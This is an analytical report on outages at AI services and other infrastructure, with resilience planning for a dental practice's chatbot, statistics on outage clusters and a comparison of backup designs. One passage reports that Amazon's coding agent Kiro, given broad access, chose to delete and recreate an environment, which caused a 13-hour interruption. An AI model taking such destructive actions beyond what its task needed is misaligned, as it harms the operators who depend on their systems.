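None of this shows how often a patient's question, sent to the programmers' chosen model through their own account, gets a usable answer within ten seconds, but they can measure that by logging every request, its result and how long it took. The log also records failures unrelated to the models. From 6 to 10 November, OpenAI had trouble charging some US business Mastercards, and API customers whose prepaid balance ran out could lose service while every model was working. A low-balance alert and a second card from another bank would have prevented that.

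### How one supplier can stop competing AI services

Cloudflare sells content delivery and protection against attacks and unwanted bots. Requests to a website that uses it pass first through Cloudflare's proxies, servers that inspect each request and forward it. On 18 November 2025, those proxies began to fail around the world. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which comes down to four steps:

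1. Engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. A query to that database began to return duplicate entries. Cloudflare used the query to build a configuration file for its bot filter, and the file doubled in size.
3. Cloudflare's systems sent the new file to every machine in its network.
4. The proxy software had a limit on the size of the file. When it met a larger one, it crashed, and visitors got an error page.

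*Cloudflare Incident* (2025) describes an outage that began at about 11:28 UTC because a file exceeded the proxy's limit of 200 entries. Service had mostly recovered by 14:30 and fully recovered by 17:06. The proxy would have stayed up if it had kept its last working file when the new one was too large, much as GitHub's DNS now keeps its last good settings.

dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* names ChatGPT among the services that went down, and news coverage that day also listed Claude. Neither company's models had to fail for this to happen, because users couldn't get past the proxies in front of them. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT and opened Claude could meet the same error from the same supplier. On 5 December 2025, claude.ai was down again for 35 minutes. IsDown's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) records that an unnamed upstream provider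 had to make the fix. Cloudflare had another outage that morning, so it was probably the provider in question.

Competing AI services can also fail together when they connect to the same outside service. On 12 November 2026, a failure in Microsoft 365 stopped Claude from reading many customers' mail and calendars, and Anthropic did not declare the problem over until the next day. ChatGPT's connection to Microsoft 365 failed in the same period. If the dental practice kept its appointments in Outlook and used an AI model to look them up, changing models that afternoon would not have helped.

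A supplier's error can start an outage that problems in the service's own systems then prolong. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* attributes a two-and-a-half-hour outage in October 2025 to an upstream provider's error that exposed an unexpected problem in Anthropic's own systems, which also slowed the recovery.

### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

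Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the same Thursday morning, US time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages are common but having all three down at once is unusual. Some users also complained about Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found none in Google's cloud status history.

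| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | One Claude model, Sonnet 5, returns errors |
| About 13:25 | Several larger Claude models begin to return errors |
| 13:30 | Grok goes down |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to block some ChatGPT and Codex users |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix, but errors later return |
| 16:16 | Claude recovers |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| About 17:00 | Grok recovers |

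Early reports said that no company had named a cause, and many of them blamed Microsoft's Azure region in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Azure's incident history. Two companies later gave causes. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed the routing error. Anthropic reported only an infrastructure issue. No company has confirmed a common cause.

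Three explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared supplier | The services fail within minutes of each other, and services that don't use the supplier stay up | Each company naming the site or supplier where it lost capacity |
| Users moving between services | The second service's traffic rises before its errors begin | Requests per minute in the hour before the failure |
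| Chance | The faults are unrelated, and traffic was normal beforehand | A full account of each fault and what set it off |

A shared supplier is the best explanation for the Claude and Grok outages, which began within about five minutes of each other. Anthropic rents a data centre called Colossus 1, also in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes Claude's errors as "Overloaded" messages, which users would see if a large block of computers had gone offline. Anthropic could also have restored Claude before Grok recovered, by moving work to its other suppliers.

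Some of the evidence fits less well. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI didn't name the partners and that Anthropic hasn't said whether it was one of them. ITPro reported that Anthropic had rented all the capacity at Colossus 1. If so, Grok was presumably running elsewhere, and the fault must have affected either more than one facility or something they share. Sonnet 5's errors came almost an hour before the Memphis outage, so Anthropic may also have had a separate problem that morning.

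According to the companies' own logs, Claude failed before Grok or at the same time, so users leaving Grok can't explain how Claude's problems began.

The ChatGPT outage seems most likely to have come from a separate fault at OpenAI that happened to occur on the same morning as the Claude and Grok outages. ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok, which is a long delay for the loss of a shared building. OpenAI logged 19 incidents in August alone, so a coincidence is plausible. Some users on X suggested that people had left Claude and Grok for ChatGPT and overloaded it. This fits the order of events and is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since extra traffic can expose an existing routing fault. But nobody has published traffic figures that support it.

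Someone choosing a backup can treat Claude and Grok as a doubtful pair until Anthropic or SpaceXAI shows that the two services don't depend on the same site.

### How much load a backup may have to carry

Even two services with nothing in common can fail one after the other if the first one's users all move to the second. Let *a* be the failed service's share of total demand, *b* the second service's share, and *m* the fraction of the failed service's demand that moves there. The second service then carries

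load = (b + m × a) / b

times its normal work. If a service with 30% of demand fails and all its users move to one with 25%, the load is (25 + 30) / 25, or 2.2 times normal. If half of them move, it is 1.6 times. If instead they spread over all the surviving services in proportion to size, each carries 100/70, or about 1.4 times its usual load.

A service with spare capacity equal to 30% of its normal load could take in only a quarter of the failed service's users. If it collapsed too, the remaining services, which normally handle 45% of demand, would face 100/45 of their normal load, again about 2.2 times.

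The formula also shows that it matters which service fails first. If two services with a 5% share each fail and everyone moves to one with 60%, its load rises by only a sixth. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude or Grok, which is another reason to doubt that people leaving those two overloaded it, at least in ordinary chat. Codex is more exposed, because Claude Code has a much larger share of programming work than Claude has of casual conversation, and one coding agent can use as much computing as many people chatting. Love's *AI meltdown* reported earlier overlapping outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity in June 2024. If ChatGPT failed first that day, spillover is a more plausible explanation, since even a small fraction of its users could overload a smaller service.

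A customer's backup service is most likely to reject requests when the main service is down, and a test run when demand is low won't reveal this.

### Preparing the chat window

The programmers first decide what the site should do when no AI service is available, because this fallback has to work even if every later step fails. The numbers below are invented.

1. *Decide what the product does without AI.* If no answer arrives within ten seconds, the chat window shows the practice's telephone number, its opening hours and fixed answers to the ten commonest questions. It keeps the patient's text so that they needn't type it again. The booking form loads separately and never waits for the chat window. The programmers test this by blocking the AI service's address and booking an appointment.

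2. *Choose a second model on different infrastructure.* They ask both companies which clouds and regions handle their requests, whether the API sits behind a service such as Cloudflare, and where they rent extra capacity. The answers may be incomplete. ITPro's list of Anthropic's infrastructure suppliers includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as SpaceX, so a rival will often overlap with it somewhere. A rival that shares one of several suppliers is still much better than one that shares the only one.

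The programmers could also buy the same model from another seller. Anthropic tracks the health of Claude on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds separately from its own API. If Anthropic's API failed, the programmers would still get nearly the same answers from another seller, but switching would not help if the model itself was faulty. Anthropic describes the Google version as "Anthropic managed", so they should ask which parts of the service are separate.

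3. *Test both models on the same tasks.* They take 200 real questions from the chat log, remove names and other personal details, and add some that would be dangerous to get wrong, such as a patient asking how many painkillers to take after an extraction. One of the dentists marks the answers. The main model gives 192 acceptable answers and the backup 181. Three of the backup's bad answers recommend doses. The programmers don't need the backup to be as good as the main model, but they do need it to be safe, so they limit it to opening hours, prices and directions. It refers everything medical to the telephone.

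4. *Reserve capacity.* Some providers sell capacity that a customer pays for whether or not it uses it. The dental site needs too little to justify this. The programmers instead check that their account's request limit covers the busiest hour of the year, and they send one chat in twenty to the backup all year round. If the key expires or the bill goes unpaid, they find out before an outage.

5. *Switch on a defined signal.* The site gets about 40 questions a day, so a rule such as "switch when a fifth of the last 50 requests fail" could take more than a day to act. The programmers have the server send a short test question every minute. After three failures in a row, new conversations go to the backup. They return only after the main model has answered every test for 15 minutes, since services often recover briefly and fail again. If both models fail, the site falls back to the telephone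 number. Both programmers get a message whenever any of this happens.

The signal also has to cover wrong answers. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept responding. One of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison.

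The programmers therefore add ten questions with known answers, which the server sends to the model every hour. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, the chance that it affects at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%, though the resulting answer may not be visibly wrong. The check would catch a model that gives the wrong opening hours or switches to another language, but probably not one that has started making slightly more mistakes. To catch that, someone has to read a few real conversations each week.

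### When Kimi K3 failed in Copilot

Copilot lets programmers choose among models from several companies, or select "Auto" and let GitHub choose. On 27 August 2026, the outside company that served one of the models, Kimi K3, had problems for a little over two hours, and at the peak more than half of the requests for that model failed. Requests on the Auto setting kept working because they went to a different model. Programmers who had picked Kimi K3 themselves could switch to another model to keep working.

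This is a good example of routing that protected users, though GitHub's report doesn't establish that Auto detected the failure and moved traffic away from Kimi K3. Auto may not have been sending requests there at all. Either way, Auto's users had agreed to accept any suitable model, and another one was available. People who had specifically chosen Kimi K3 got errors because GitHub had no second supplier of that model, though it is now looking into one.

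The conditions were also favorable, because only one model failed and the rest of Copilot worked. Ten days earlier, GitHub's shared sign-in path had failed, and switching models was little help because Copilot needed that path for every model.

The dental site can copy the useful part by deciding in advance which requests can go to any approved model. A question about parking can go to any of them, but if the main model stops answering halfway through changing an appointment, the site should end the conversation by giving the telephone number, because the second model may not have a record of which steps the first has completed.

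### What a second model costs

Testing costs more than the subscription. AI companies replace their models often, and each time the team has to run the 200 questions again and find a dentist to mark the answers. With two providers, this happens about twice as often. Instructions that work well for one model may also need rewriting for the other, which leaves the team with two sets to keep up to date.

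A backup model may answer differently from the main model even when both pass testing. One may quote a price range and the other a single figure, and a patient who asks twice during an outage may get both. Differences in format can do more harm. If a clinic's chat window lets the model look up free appointments, the lookup requires dates in a fixed format, and a backup that writes 3/9 for 3 September may search for appointments on 9 March instead.

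Patients type medical details into chat windows even when nobody asks for them, so the practice needs a data agreement with the second company before sending it any patient's message. It may also have to mention the company in its privacy notice. Without a plan, staff are likely to improvise, and a receptionist who pastes a patient's message into a personal chatbot account to keep working creates a privacy breach. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including whether anyone had opened new vendor accounts "just for now" and whether those had become permanent.

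The code that chooses between providers can also fail or be attacked, as LiteLLM was. For a site with one chat window and two providers, a short function in the site's own code is safer than a separate routing service because it doesn't need another server to be running, though it can still have bugs.

These costs are hard to justify for the dental practice. If its provider is available 99.5% of the time and patients ask 40 questions a day, about one question every five days goes unanswered, and that patient sees a telephone number instead. The first step of the plan deals with nearly all the harm, and the programmers could reasonably stop there. But a company that uses AI to answer the telephones of 500 practices should pay for the second provider, the reserved capacity and the regular tests, because its customers have no product left when the model stops.

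### Running a model on one's own machine

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Notebookcheck recommends keeping such a model on local hardware as a more dependable backup than a second subscription. It mentions Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is free and needs a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, but says such models don't match the quality of large cloud models.

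Lower quality may be acceptable in a backup that only gives opening hours and directions. A self-hosted model has other advantages. Patients' messages stay on machines the practice controls. The model doesn't change unless someone changes it, so last year's test results remain valid. A rush of other companies' customers can't use up its capacity.

But a self-hosted model is still a single point of failure, and the practice is now responsible for it. One graphics card can serve only a limited number of conversations at once, and somebody has to install security updates and notice when the machine stops. An office computer also depends on the office's electricity and internet connection. Renting a machine in the cloud region that already runs the site avoids that dependence. Sharing the region adds little risk, because if the region fails, the chat window goes down with the site anyway.

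| Backup | Fails when | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone number and fixed answers | Nobody picks up the phone | No AI answers |
| Same model from another cloud | The model itself is faulty | Almost none |
| A competitor's model | Both companies need the failed supplier, or other customers overload it | Needs its own tests and instructions |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The machine breaks or gets too many questions | Usually weaker, but stable |

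Open-weight models also let two hosting companies run the same model. If both use the same version and settings, their answers should be close, so most of the duplicate testing is unnecessary. This makes AI services a little more like DNS, where any provider can serve the same record. Small differences between the hosts can still affect quality, so each needs a short test. The programmers also need to check that the two hosts don't rent their graphics cards from the same data centre.

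## Telling a common cause from a coincidence

A team can ask two hosting companies where they rent their graphics cards, but if either doesn't answer, the team has to work out from past outages which suppliers share a weakness. Outages that come close together can be misleading, as with the AI failures of 3 September. In a larger cluster in November 2026, five big American organisations had serious outages within six days, and officials, bankers and engineers disagreed about whether they were linked.

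### What failed from 12 to 17 November

| Organisation | What failed | How long | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook email, Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 services | 23 hours 50 minutes, 12–13 November | A defect from July, exposed by high load and reduced capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and radio links for air traffic control | About 4¾ hours, 13 November | A flood of messages after work on a router |
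| JPMorgan Chase | Payments and some online banking | Until the evening of 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware |
| Apple | Apple Pay, iCloud, the App Store and support | Part of 17 November | A faulty internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | NSANet, its internal classified network | Not stated, 17 November | Maintenance, specifically security patching according to the director of national intelligence |

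Microsoft has explained its outage in the most detail. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes an update that Microsoft made in July for its network gateway servers, which connect users to their email. Under heavy load, a defect in the update made parts of Windows compete for the same lock until the server ran out of processor time and memory. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect is worse on machines with more. The update then ran worldwide for over three months without trouble.

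On 12 November three ordinary conditions coincided. Microsoft (2026) lists them in its final report as planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic to the email gateways, and the daily peak in North America. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), said the reduction "had no impact on its own". But when one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed in the same way, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

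Waiting requests immediately overwhelmed servers that came back. The usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the period of impact as 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 on Friday, though some users had partial access.

The explanation for the outage at the FAA, which runs US air traffic control, has changed since November. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The government stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but did not attribute all of them directly to the stop. It found that roughly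 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised older equipment. Early findings pointed to two sites, one of them a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router.

On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper wire to fibre had made worse. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a more critical account the next day. He said technicians had failed to install the router in October, then returned on 13 November and forced the installation through despite a flaw in the fibre line. In a third account, covered in Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December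 that a configuration error and poor monitoring had contributed. The router's maker had already said that the device worked as the installer had configured it. They disagree about who was at fault, but all say the flood began with work on the FAA's own network. Controllers also had trouble with their backup lines, so there clearly was a common cause inside the FAA.

Less is known about the other three. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quotes the bank's spokesman, who blamed a software bug in an "on-premise hardware system". Transactions were back to normal that evening, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*. Apple blamed an internal update. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that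 the NSA said NSANet went offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

### Counting failures only once

Some of the apparent cluster came from people reporting one failure under several names. While Chase's service was disrupted, customers also reported problems at other banks and at Zelle, a money-transfer service. JPMorgan's spokesman said transactions at those banks were slow only when Chase was the other party, and Zelle's operator said its network was fully working.

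The journalist Koebler (2026) describes a smaller, similar case in *Everything*. On 17 November, Koebler couldn't rent a Lime bike, suspected the bike and then the phone signal, and found that Uber wouldn't take a payment either. Both failed because Apple Pay was down. Someone who complained about Lime and Uber that afternoon would have added two more services to that day's list of outages.

Downdetector, a website that collects such complaints, flagged 67 US services that day, compared with 16 on a typical day. Over the whole week it received 6.4 million US reports, four times the usual number (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Nearly 3.9 million of those concerned Microsoft, so most of the spike came from a single outage. The other reports, about 2.5 million, were still one and a half times the usual weekly total of 1.6 million.

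### Who blamed what

Senator Mark Warner, who co-chairs the Senate's cybersecurity caucus, said there was "good reason to believe" that the outages were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. AI tools now find security flaws faster than organisations can comfortably fix them, so organisations rush to install fixes and sometimes break things.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, holds a similar view. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he linked the week's disruptions to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. In October, researchers using AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many of the world's websites, and Clayton said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. "That is what has happened at the NSA today," he told Fox News. A week later, Bank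 of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed AI-driven security patching for recent glitches at banks, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

The patching explanation fits the NSA best, because the official who oversees US intelligence agencies gave it for that outage the same day. It is possible for Chase and Apple, since a "software bug" or an "internal update" might involve a security fix, but neither company's statement settles whether it did, and Moynihan runs a different bank. It fits Microsoft poorly, because a rush to patch in November can't explain why a defect from July surfaced then, even if the July fix closed a security hole. Microsoft did not answer when Associated Press reporters asked what that fix was for. The explanation also fits the FAA poorly, because L3Harris was moving the agency's lines from copper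 to fibre, an upgrade that began long before the PHP alert.

President Trump blamed the age of the air traffic control system, which he called "ancient", and after the outage Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion. Old equipment failed to cope with the flood, but the flood came from a new router, so the lesson is as much about how to replace old systems as about the risk of keeping them. Age does not explain Microsoft's defect, which was worst on its newer machines.

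Mark Giles, who directs research at Ookla, Downdetector's parent company, thought the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, agreed. She told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that the incidents had very little in common and that failures have cascaded from one machine to the next for decades.

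Many people online suspected AI agents. Microsoft said its outage did not come from "AI / agents", and its detailed account of the gateway servers supports this. The statement was too short to show whether it also ruled out AI help in writing the July update. The Trump administration said it had "zero" indication of an attack or of a link between the outages.

A looser argument is that the outages arose from similar conditions but had no common cause. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering, told Walker that organisations under pressure to work faster and more cheaply are cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. Koebler likewise sees no direct connection between the failures but traces them to similar origins in years of neglect. This may be right, and Microsoft's load tests are a fair example of an inadequate check. But if it is right, outages should become more frequent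 over the years, which can be checked against outage data.

### How one flaw makes thousands of organisations change at once

Suppose researchers find a flaw in PHP that lets an attacker take over a website. PHP's maintainers publish a corrected version, and governments urge everyone to install it. The correction also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to do this. Organisations therefore have days to install a change they might normally test for weeks.

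The correction may contain a mistake that breaks every system of a certain kind in the same way. Or the correction may be sound, but each organisation breaks something of its own while installing it. For example, a server restarted for the first time in a year may need a password that has expired, or a setting that someone typed in by hand and never saved. Clayton's remark that some systems did not come back up fits this second kind of failure. In Rausand's terms, the root causes differ between organisations, and the date of the alert is the coupling factor.

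As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 organisations each have a 1 in 500 chance that an update causes a serious outage, about 20 of them will have one. If their updates are spread over 100 days, that averages one outage every five days, and few people will see a pattern. If they all update within five days, the average rises to four outages a day, or eight if haste also doubles the risk.

The clearest earlier example of simultaneous change is a faulty file from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers' machines new rules for detecting attacks. One rule called for a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing piece crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many could not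 stay on long enough to receive a correction, so people had to delete the file by hand on each machine. Airlines, hospitals and banks went down at the same time. Some had kept the software one version behind for safety, but that setting did not apply to the rule files.

The CrowdStrike failures were easy to connect because the machines crashed in the same way within about an hour of each other. Failures caused by a wave of PHP updates are much harder to connect. Organisations install the updates on different days, their systems fail in different ways, and a bank has little reason to tell the public that its outage began with a security fix.

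Java is a weaker candidate for the common cause of the November outages. The security company Calif used AI to help find a flaw in it, and US authorities urged organisations to install Oracle's fix, but their advisory came as the run of outages was ending. Java could still cause failures later.

A small team can't choose when an alert arrives, but it can avoid changing its main system and its backup at the same time. The dental site's programmers could install an urgent fix on the backup server first, restart it and run a test release, then update the live site a few hours later. They may not be able to wait longer than that if attackers are already using the flaw.

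### How surprising are four large outages in a week?

Downdetector defines a large outage as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. Giles told Gioino that these happen slightly more than once a week on average, and that there were four in the week in question. The NSA outage can't be one of the four, since the public doesn't use NSANet and wouldn't report problems with it.

The simplest model of coincidence is the Poisson distribution, which gives the number of events in a period if they happen at a steady average rate and independently of one another. With an average of λ per week, the probability of exactly k is

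P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Taking "a little more than one" as 1.1, the probability of four or more is

1 − e^(−1.1) × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1²/2 + 1.1³/6) ≈ 0.026

| Large outages in the week | Share of weeks | Weeks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 17.3 |
| 1 | 36.6% | 19.0 |
| 2 | 20.1% | 10.5 |
| 3 | 7.4% | 3.8 |
| 4 or more | 2.6% | 1.3 |

So even if the outages were unrelated, we should expect a week like this about once a year. Such weeks would make up 1.9% of all weeks at an average of 1.0 outages a week, and 3.8% at an average of 1.25.

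The table also understates how often people will notice a cluster, because they can notice one in any seven-day period, not just a calendar week. At a rate of 1.1 a week there are about 57 large outages a year, and for each there is a 10% chance that at least three others occurred in the previous seven days. That happens nearly six times a year, although some of those outages belong to the same cluster.

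The model's assumptions are too simple. It predicts a week with more than four large outages about once every three and a half years, but the past year had two, one of them Christmas week. Real outages bunch together more than independent ones would. The rate probably changes with the season and the load, and one failure at a cloud provider can push several of its customers over 50,000 reports. This bunching makes four large outages in a week even less remarkable, but it also means that some clusters have a common cause, and counting outages doesn't reveal which ones. The count also gives Apple's 81,000 reports the same weight as Microsoft's millions.

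A cluster can still be weak evidence for an explanation. If hurried patching had doubled the rate to 2.2 large outages a week, four or more would come in 18% of weeks instead of 2.6%. The bad week is therefore about seven times likelier if Warner is right about a general rise. But a doubled rate should also have produced about nine large outages in 30 days, instead of the usual five or so, and Gioino reports that the 30-day count was typical because October had been quiet. Those 30 days cover most of the time since the PHP alert, when patching was probably most hurried, so the month's count offsets much of the evidence from that week. Patching could still have caused the NSA's outage or another particular one.

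The longer record doesn't show the internet getting worse either. Leaving the pandemic years aside, Downdetector's US and British data show outages falling since about 2022. Giles has seen a cycle at banks over the past three or four years. A bank launches something new and spends less on resilience, outages increase, customers complain, and the bank invests in resilience again. Downdetector's data cover only problems that users notice and report, and they don't identify causes. No US agency publishes a running count to check them against.

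### Does AI-written code cause more outages?

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on 16 November that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. This differs from Warner's claim, since the flaws that AI finds are mostly in code that people wrote. It also differs from the claim that coding agents overload platforms such as GitHub, which they can do even if every line they write is correct.

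*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted, or undone, did not rise. If that share stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of bad changes also doubles. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an outage. A company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 can expect two outages a month instead of one, unless each change becomes half as risky.

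Reverts are also an imperfect sign of defects, because teams revert some changes for harmless reasons and can't revert a defect before they find it. For that reason, Microsoft's July update would have looked like a success in October. A result from one company also may not hold at others with weaker reviews or tests.

The best-known reports of AI contributing to outages concern Amazon. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to an environment, which the agent chose to delete and recreate, causing a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed user error, specifically overly broad access settings, and said that it affected one cost-tracking service in one region in China. Both accounts can be true, since the agent took a destructive action and a person had given it the access to do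 so. The case is a good reason to restrict what agents may do to live systems, but it involves an agent operating a system and so provides little evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

In March the newspaper reported that Amazon had called engineers together to discuss a series of outages in its shopping business, and that an internal note had mentioned AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Outsiders can't check this without the incident records. Amazon has an interest in defending tools it sells, but only it has seen all the evidence.

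Companies that sell monitoring make stronger claims on weaker evidence. TechRadar's *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming*, an opinion piece by an executive at the monitoring company APIContext, presents several figures as a trend. The share of cloud services that achieved 99.99% uptime fell from 18% in 2022 to 7% in 2023, and in the latest analysis none of 27 services achieved 99.999%. That is a stricter target, so the last figure can't be compared with the first two. The fall from 18% to 7% came before coding agents were in wide use. The piece also cites outside data in which average weekly API downtime rose from 34 to 55 minutes between early 2024 and early 2025. That increase may be real, but the figures don't separate companies that use a lot of AI from those that use little.

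Its examples, Amazon's DNS failure of October 2025 and Cloudflare's configuration failure a month later, don't help. It acknowledges that nobody classed the Cloudflare failure as a problem of AI-written code, and both failures had well-documented causes of a kind that human engineers have created without AI.

The rise in short API failures and the fall in large public outages can both be real, because brief errors seldom make 50,000 people complain. Neither trend separates AI's effect from other causes. To measure that effect, companies would need to label which changes AI wrote, record which changes caused outages, and compare AI-written changes with human ones of similar size and risk. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to think that AI probably increases the number of faulty changes wherever it increases the number of changes and testing doesn't improve to match.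 There is no good evidence that AI caused the November outages.

### A checklist for the next cluster

Someone who sees two suppliers fail in the same week can use these checks before deciding that they make a bad pair.

1. *Remove duplicates.* Find out which organisations had a fault of their own and which only depended on one that did. Dependence on a failed service is important for planning, but it isn't a second failure.

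2. *Find the shared component or change.* Each organisation should name the same supplier, package version, update or building. "Both were patching" is too vague, because large organisations are nearly always patching something.

3. *Check the order of events.* The shared change must come before every failure that it is supposed to explain, and there should be a reason for any delay. Microsoft's defect waited more than three months, and the company could explain what finally triggered it.

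4. *Compare the faults.* The same error message, crashing program or bad file in several places is strong evidence. Different faults don't rule out a common trigger, but then each organisation has to show how the trigger led to its own fault.

5. *Look for those that changed and stayed up.* If 5% of organisations that installed a fix had an outage that week, and so did 5% of similar organisations that didn't install it, the fix is probably innocent. News coverage almost never includes this comparison, because nobody reports on a bank that worked.

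6. *Undo the change or reproduce the fault.* The FAA's network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from the two suspect sites, and investigators later recreated what had happened at El Dorado. This established where the flood came from even while people still argued about why.

7. *Count over a longer period.* Use a threshold that somebody chose before the cluster, and include the quiet weeks on either side. If the supposed cause is still present, the rate should stay high.

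8. *Wait for the final report and read it against the first one.* Early accounts change, as Microsoft's did over its missing capacity and the FAA's did over its router. Until then, record the pair of suppliers as doubtful, with a note of what evidence would settle the question.

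## Choosing a second region or a second cloud

Once a team knows which suppliers make a sound pair, it has to decide how much backup to buy. The dental site could spread over several data centres in one cloud region, keep a backup in another region, or run on a second company's cloud as well. A *multi-region* setup uses two or more regions of one provider, and a *multi-cloud* setup uses two or more providers.

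They compare such designs by two targets. The *recovery time objective* is the longest acceptable wait before the service works again, and the *recovery point objective* is the longest acceptable stretch of recent data to lose. The dental practice can manage with telephones for a day, so its recovery time objective can be fairly long. But if it loses a day of bookings, patients will turn up for appointments that nobody knows about, so its recovery point objective must be much shorter.

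### What each design survives

The recovery figures below for designs with a second region come from AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* (DR means disaster recovery). The other figures are rough estimates.

| Design | Survives | Recovery time | Recent data lost | What the team duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several zones in one region | Loss of a data centre | Seconds to minutes | Little or none | Servers and database, in another zone |
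| Cold backup in another region | Loss of a region | Up to 24 hours | Hours | Data, code and settings |
| Warm backup, servers off (*pilot light*) | Loss of a region | Tens of minutes | Tens of minutes | The above, plus a live database |
| Warm backup, servers on (*warm standby*) | Loss of a region | Minutes | Minutes | A small running copy of everything |
| Two active regions | Loss of a region | Near zero | Near zero | A full-size copy of everything |
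| Two active clouds | Loss of a provider | Near zero if the design works | Depends on how the team copies data | Everything, rebuilt for another platform |
| Second DNS provider | Loss of a DNS company | Seconds | None | DNS records |

Running an application in several zones protects it if one building fails. W.Media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026) reports that a Google data centre in the Netherlands lost grid power and then cooling in July 2026, and Google had to switch machines off. Google Cloud (2026) puts the interruption at 14 hours and 55 minutes, slightly longer than Amazon's October 2025 outage. Google's outage affected only one zone, so an application with a working copy in another zone could have kept running. Amazon's fault affected its whole Virginia region, so extra zones there did not protect against it.

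A cold backup is the cheapest protection against losing a region. The team stores copies of its data elsewhere and builds servers there only after a failure, preferably from a script, because people rebuilding a system from memory forget settings. During Amazon's outage, sign-in to its management website recovered at 1:25 a.m. Pacific time. A team that started a six-hour rebuild then would have finished at about 7:25 a.m., well before Amazon's full recovery at 2:20 p.m. A site that only needed DynamoDB could have got it back by 2:40 a.m. just by waiting, but at 1:25 nobody knew how long the outage would last.

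The data missing from that backup would have been intact but unreachable in Virginia. The team would have had to merge the old region's bookings with the new ones afterwards, which is tedious but much better than losing them.

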